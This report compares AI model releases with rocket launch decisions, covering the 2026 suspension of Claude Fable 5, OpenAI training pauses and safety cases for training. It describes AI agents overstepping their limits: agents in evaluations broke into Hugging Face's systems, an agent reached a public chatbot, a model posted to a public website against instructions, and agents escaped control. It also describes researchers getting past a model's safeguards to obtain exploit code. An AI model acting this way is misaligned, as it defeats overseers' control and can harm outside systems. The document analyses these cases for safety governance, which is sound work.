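Before a rocket launches, controllers poll every station, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that nobody has to win an argument to stop it. But they describe an AI release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. By launch week, those earlier choices may have left managers little to decide. Shuttle launches resembled AI releases in this respect more than the final poll suggests, since NASA had waived the requirement for a backup seal almost three years before *Challenger*'s final flight.

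Physics sets some rocket launch windows, and a mission to Mars that misses one has to wait about 26 months for the next. Nothing comparable fixes the date of an AI release, so a company can postpone it, although it may lose customers while it waits. A delay in developing models may be harder to make up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers expect an early advantage to grow into a durable lead once models help build their successors. If the developers are right, losing a month of training could set a company back more than losing a month of selling a finished model.

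The fault in *Challenger*'s seals showed within two minutes of lift-off. A fault in a hosted model may also show quickly, as it did with a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which OpenAI began withdrawing within days. But if someone quietly uses a model to plan an attack, investigators may never connect the attack to the model.

Astronauts accept some danger when they board, but most people whom an AI model could harm have no choice about the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and nearly all the victims of such harm would be outside the company.

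Shuttle launches and AI releases both recur, but successive shuttle flights used much the same boosters, while each new model may behave differently from the last. A good record is therefore weaker evidence about the next model than about the next shuttle flight. Frequent releases also make it easier to hold one back. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the newsletter writer thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that releases now came so fast that everyone could skip one without losing much.

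### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that deployment comes in many types and degrees. For example, on June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it for defensive cybersecurity.

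Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it began removing both models for everyone the same day, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The order followed a report from Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted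 its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Most of this explanation comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order and had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, confirms that Washington cited national security and adds that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

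Whoever was right about the danger, Anthropic could remove the model, change its safeguards and restore it in under three weeks. It couldn't have done this if it had published the model's weights. The new classifier works because requests pass through servers Anthropic controls, and people running their own copies could leave it out.

The case is weaker evidence that a company would withdraw a model voluntarily. Anthropic acted under a legal order, and warned that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. A company that discovers a possible danger itself would have to take the product away from customers who already rely on it, perhaps on evidence no clearer than Amazon's report.

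A rule written before release could help a company decide whether to withdraw a model. Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic proposes to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal doesn't specify a score at which the company would withdraw the model.

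### What withdrawal cannot undo

Ending access to a hosted model prevents further use, but it doesn't repair damage from an earlier attack or make users forget what they have learned. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a harmless example of how information spreads. During an internal test, a model that had been told to report only on the company's messaging system posted a new method for training small language models to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but participants in a public contest had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited the method, including one by an Anthropic model. Instructions for a weapon could spread the same way.

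A company can limit such damage by starting with a few users, but it will also learn less. Suppose one user in 100,000 runs into a serious fault each week. A release to a million people would expose the fault about ten times in the first week, while a week's trial with 10,000 people would have only about a 10 percent chance of exposing it at all. A trial that finds no serious fault is therefore weak evidence that a wider release would be safe.

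A company that plans to publish a model's weights can host the model first and look for faults while it can still correct them. Publication does have an advantage for users, because a government order to the developer could not switch off their copies the way one switched off Fable 5.

### Danger before release

Rockets can kill people before launch. In 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test of Apollo 1. AI models can also cause harm before release, including to people who have nothing to do with the testing. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluations, so a rule about who may buy a finished model would not have stopped them.

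Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research say that 2026 brought the first series of real incidents in which AI agents escaped human control but people could still contain them, and that all the incidents began in "internal deployment". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses that term more narrowly, for employees' practical use of a model, and puts training and testing in an earlier research stage. By OpenAI's definition, the Hugging Face break-in happened during research, so a safety check that applied only when employees began using a model would have come too late.

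Written policies have been slower to cover these stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies its risk process to models the company has released to outsiders, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

Internal use can also reveal problems while few people have access. OpenAI gave some staff a model designed to work alone for long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited use. When it replayed some earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

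OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it makes a broader case for small steps and continual testing in *How we think about safety and alignment*. This is a good argument against relying on a list of tests written years earlier. But a company learns from a warning only if someone understands it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorized network traffic in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

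### Pauses and safety cases for training

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its staff reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The two-week pause in training applied to reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and may let it use software tools as it learns.

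OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again in September, after an agent reached a public chatbot. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any security incidents.

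A developer can usually undo a decision to pause. It keeps the partly trained model and can resume training later, so its main loss is time, although rivals may use that time to get ahead.

On September 28, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this should ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover later use by employees or customers.

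The proposed procedure that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* resembles a launch poll. Someone who did not write the safety case writes a dissent identifying possible weaknesses in it, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If a new security flaw might invalidate the safety case, staff must be ready to pause every affected run.

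This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as NASA's usual practice did before the *Challenger* teleconference. But senior company staff hold the vetoes, and the guidelines leave them to judge how good an argument has to be. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

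Outsiders have begun to examine training too. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose first projects concern models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

### Where a fixed criterion belongs

Suppose a company gains 10 units by releasing a safe model. A dangerous one would do 100 units of harm if the company hosted it and soon withdrew it, or 400 if it published the weights. A company that counted all of this harm should host the model only if the chance of danger is below about 9 percent, and publish the weights only if it is below about 2.4 percent. If launch pressure lowers the managers' estimate from a correct 5 percent to 2 percent, their decision about hosting won't change, but they will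 wrongly publish the weights, at an average loss of 10.5 units.

Pressure can also worsen the decision about hosting. If the true chance is 12 percent and the managers think it is 5 percent, they will host a model they should have held back. But the average loss from that mistake is 3.2, and they can learn from the mistake before the next release. A fixed rule is therefore less useful for hosted access, especially if it would stop managers from using what they learn.

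Repetition also lets standards slip, as they did at NASA, without anyone choosing to lower them very far. If a company cuts its testing time by a tenth with each model, each cut looks modest, but after seven cuts less than half the original time remains. A company could limit this by comparing each plan with the original standard as well as with the previous release. It could also set the conditions for widening and withdrawing access before any customer has access.

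Publishing the weights of a highly capable model is the kind of AI release most like a rocket launch, because it happens at one moment and nobody can reverse it. A strict criterion, fixed early and checked by someone outside the launch team, has the clearest value for this kind of release.

A training run with access to tools comes next. The developer can stop it, but possibly not before an agent has affected someone else's systems. The finished model doesn't exist yet, so a criterion for starting the run can't depend on testing it, but can require working containment and monitoring. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access. Further criteria could apply as the model improves. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a shared capability threshold.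 OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore prompt the demonstration of safeguards too late.

Internal use needs its own check before most employees get access. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory evaluation of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before wider use within the company. Another reason for such a check, given by Pistillo and colleagues, is that a model with unwanted aims could pass them on to a successor it helps train, and withdrawing the first model wouldn't repair the second. This is a prediction about more autonomous systems, but if it is right, giving a model a large role in AI research would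 be harder to reverse than offering it to customers.
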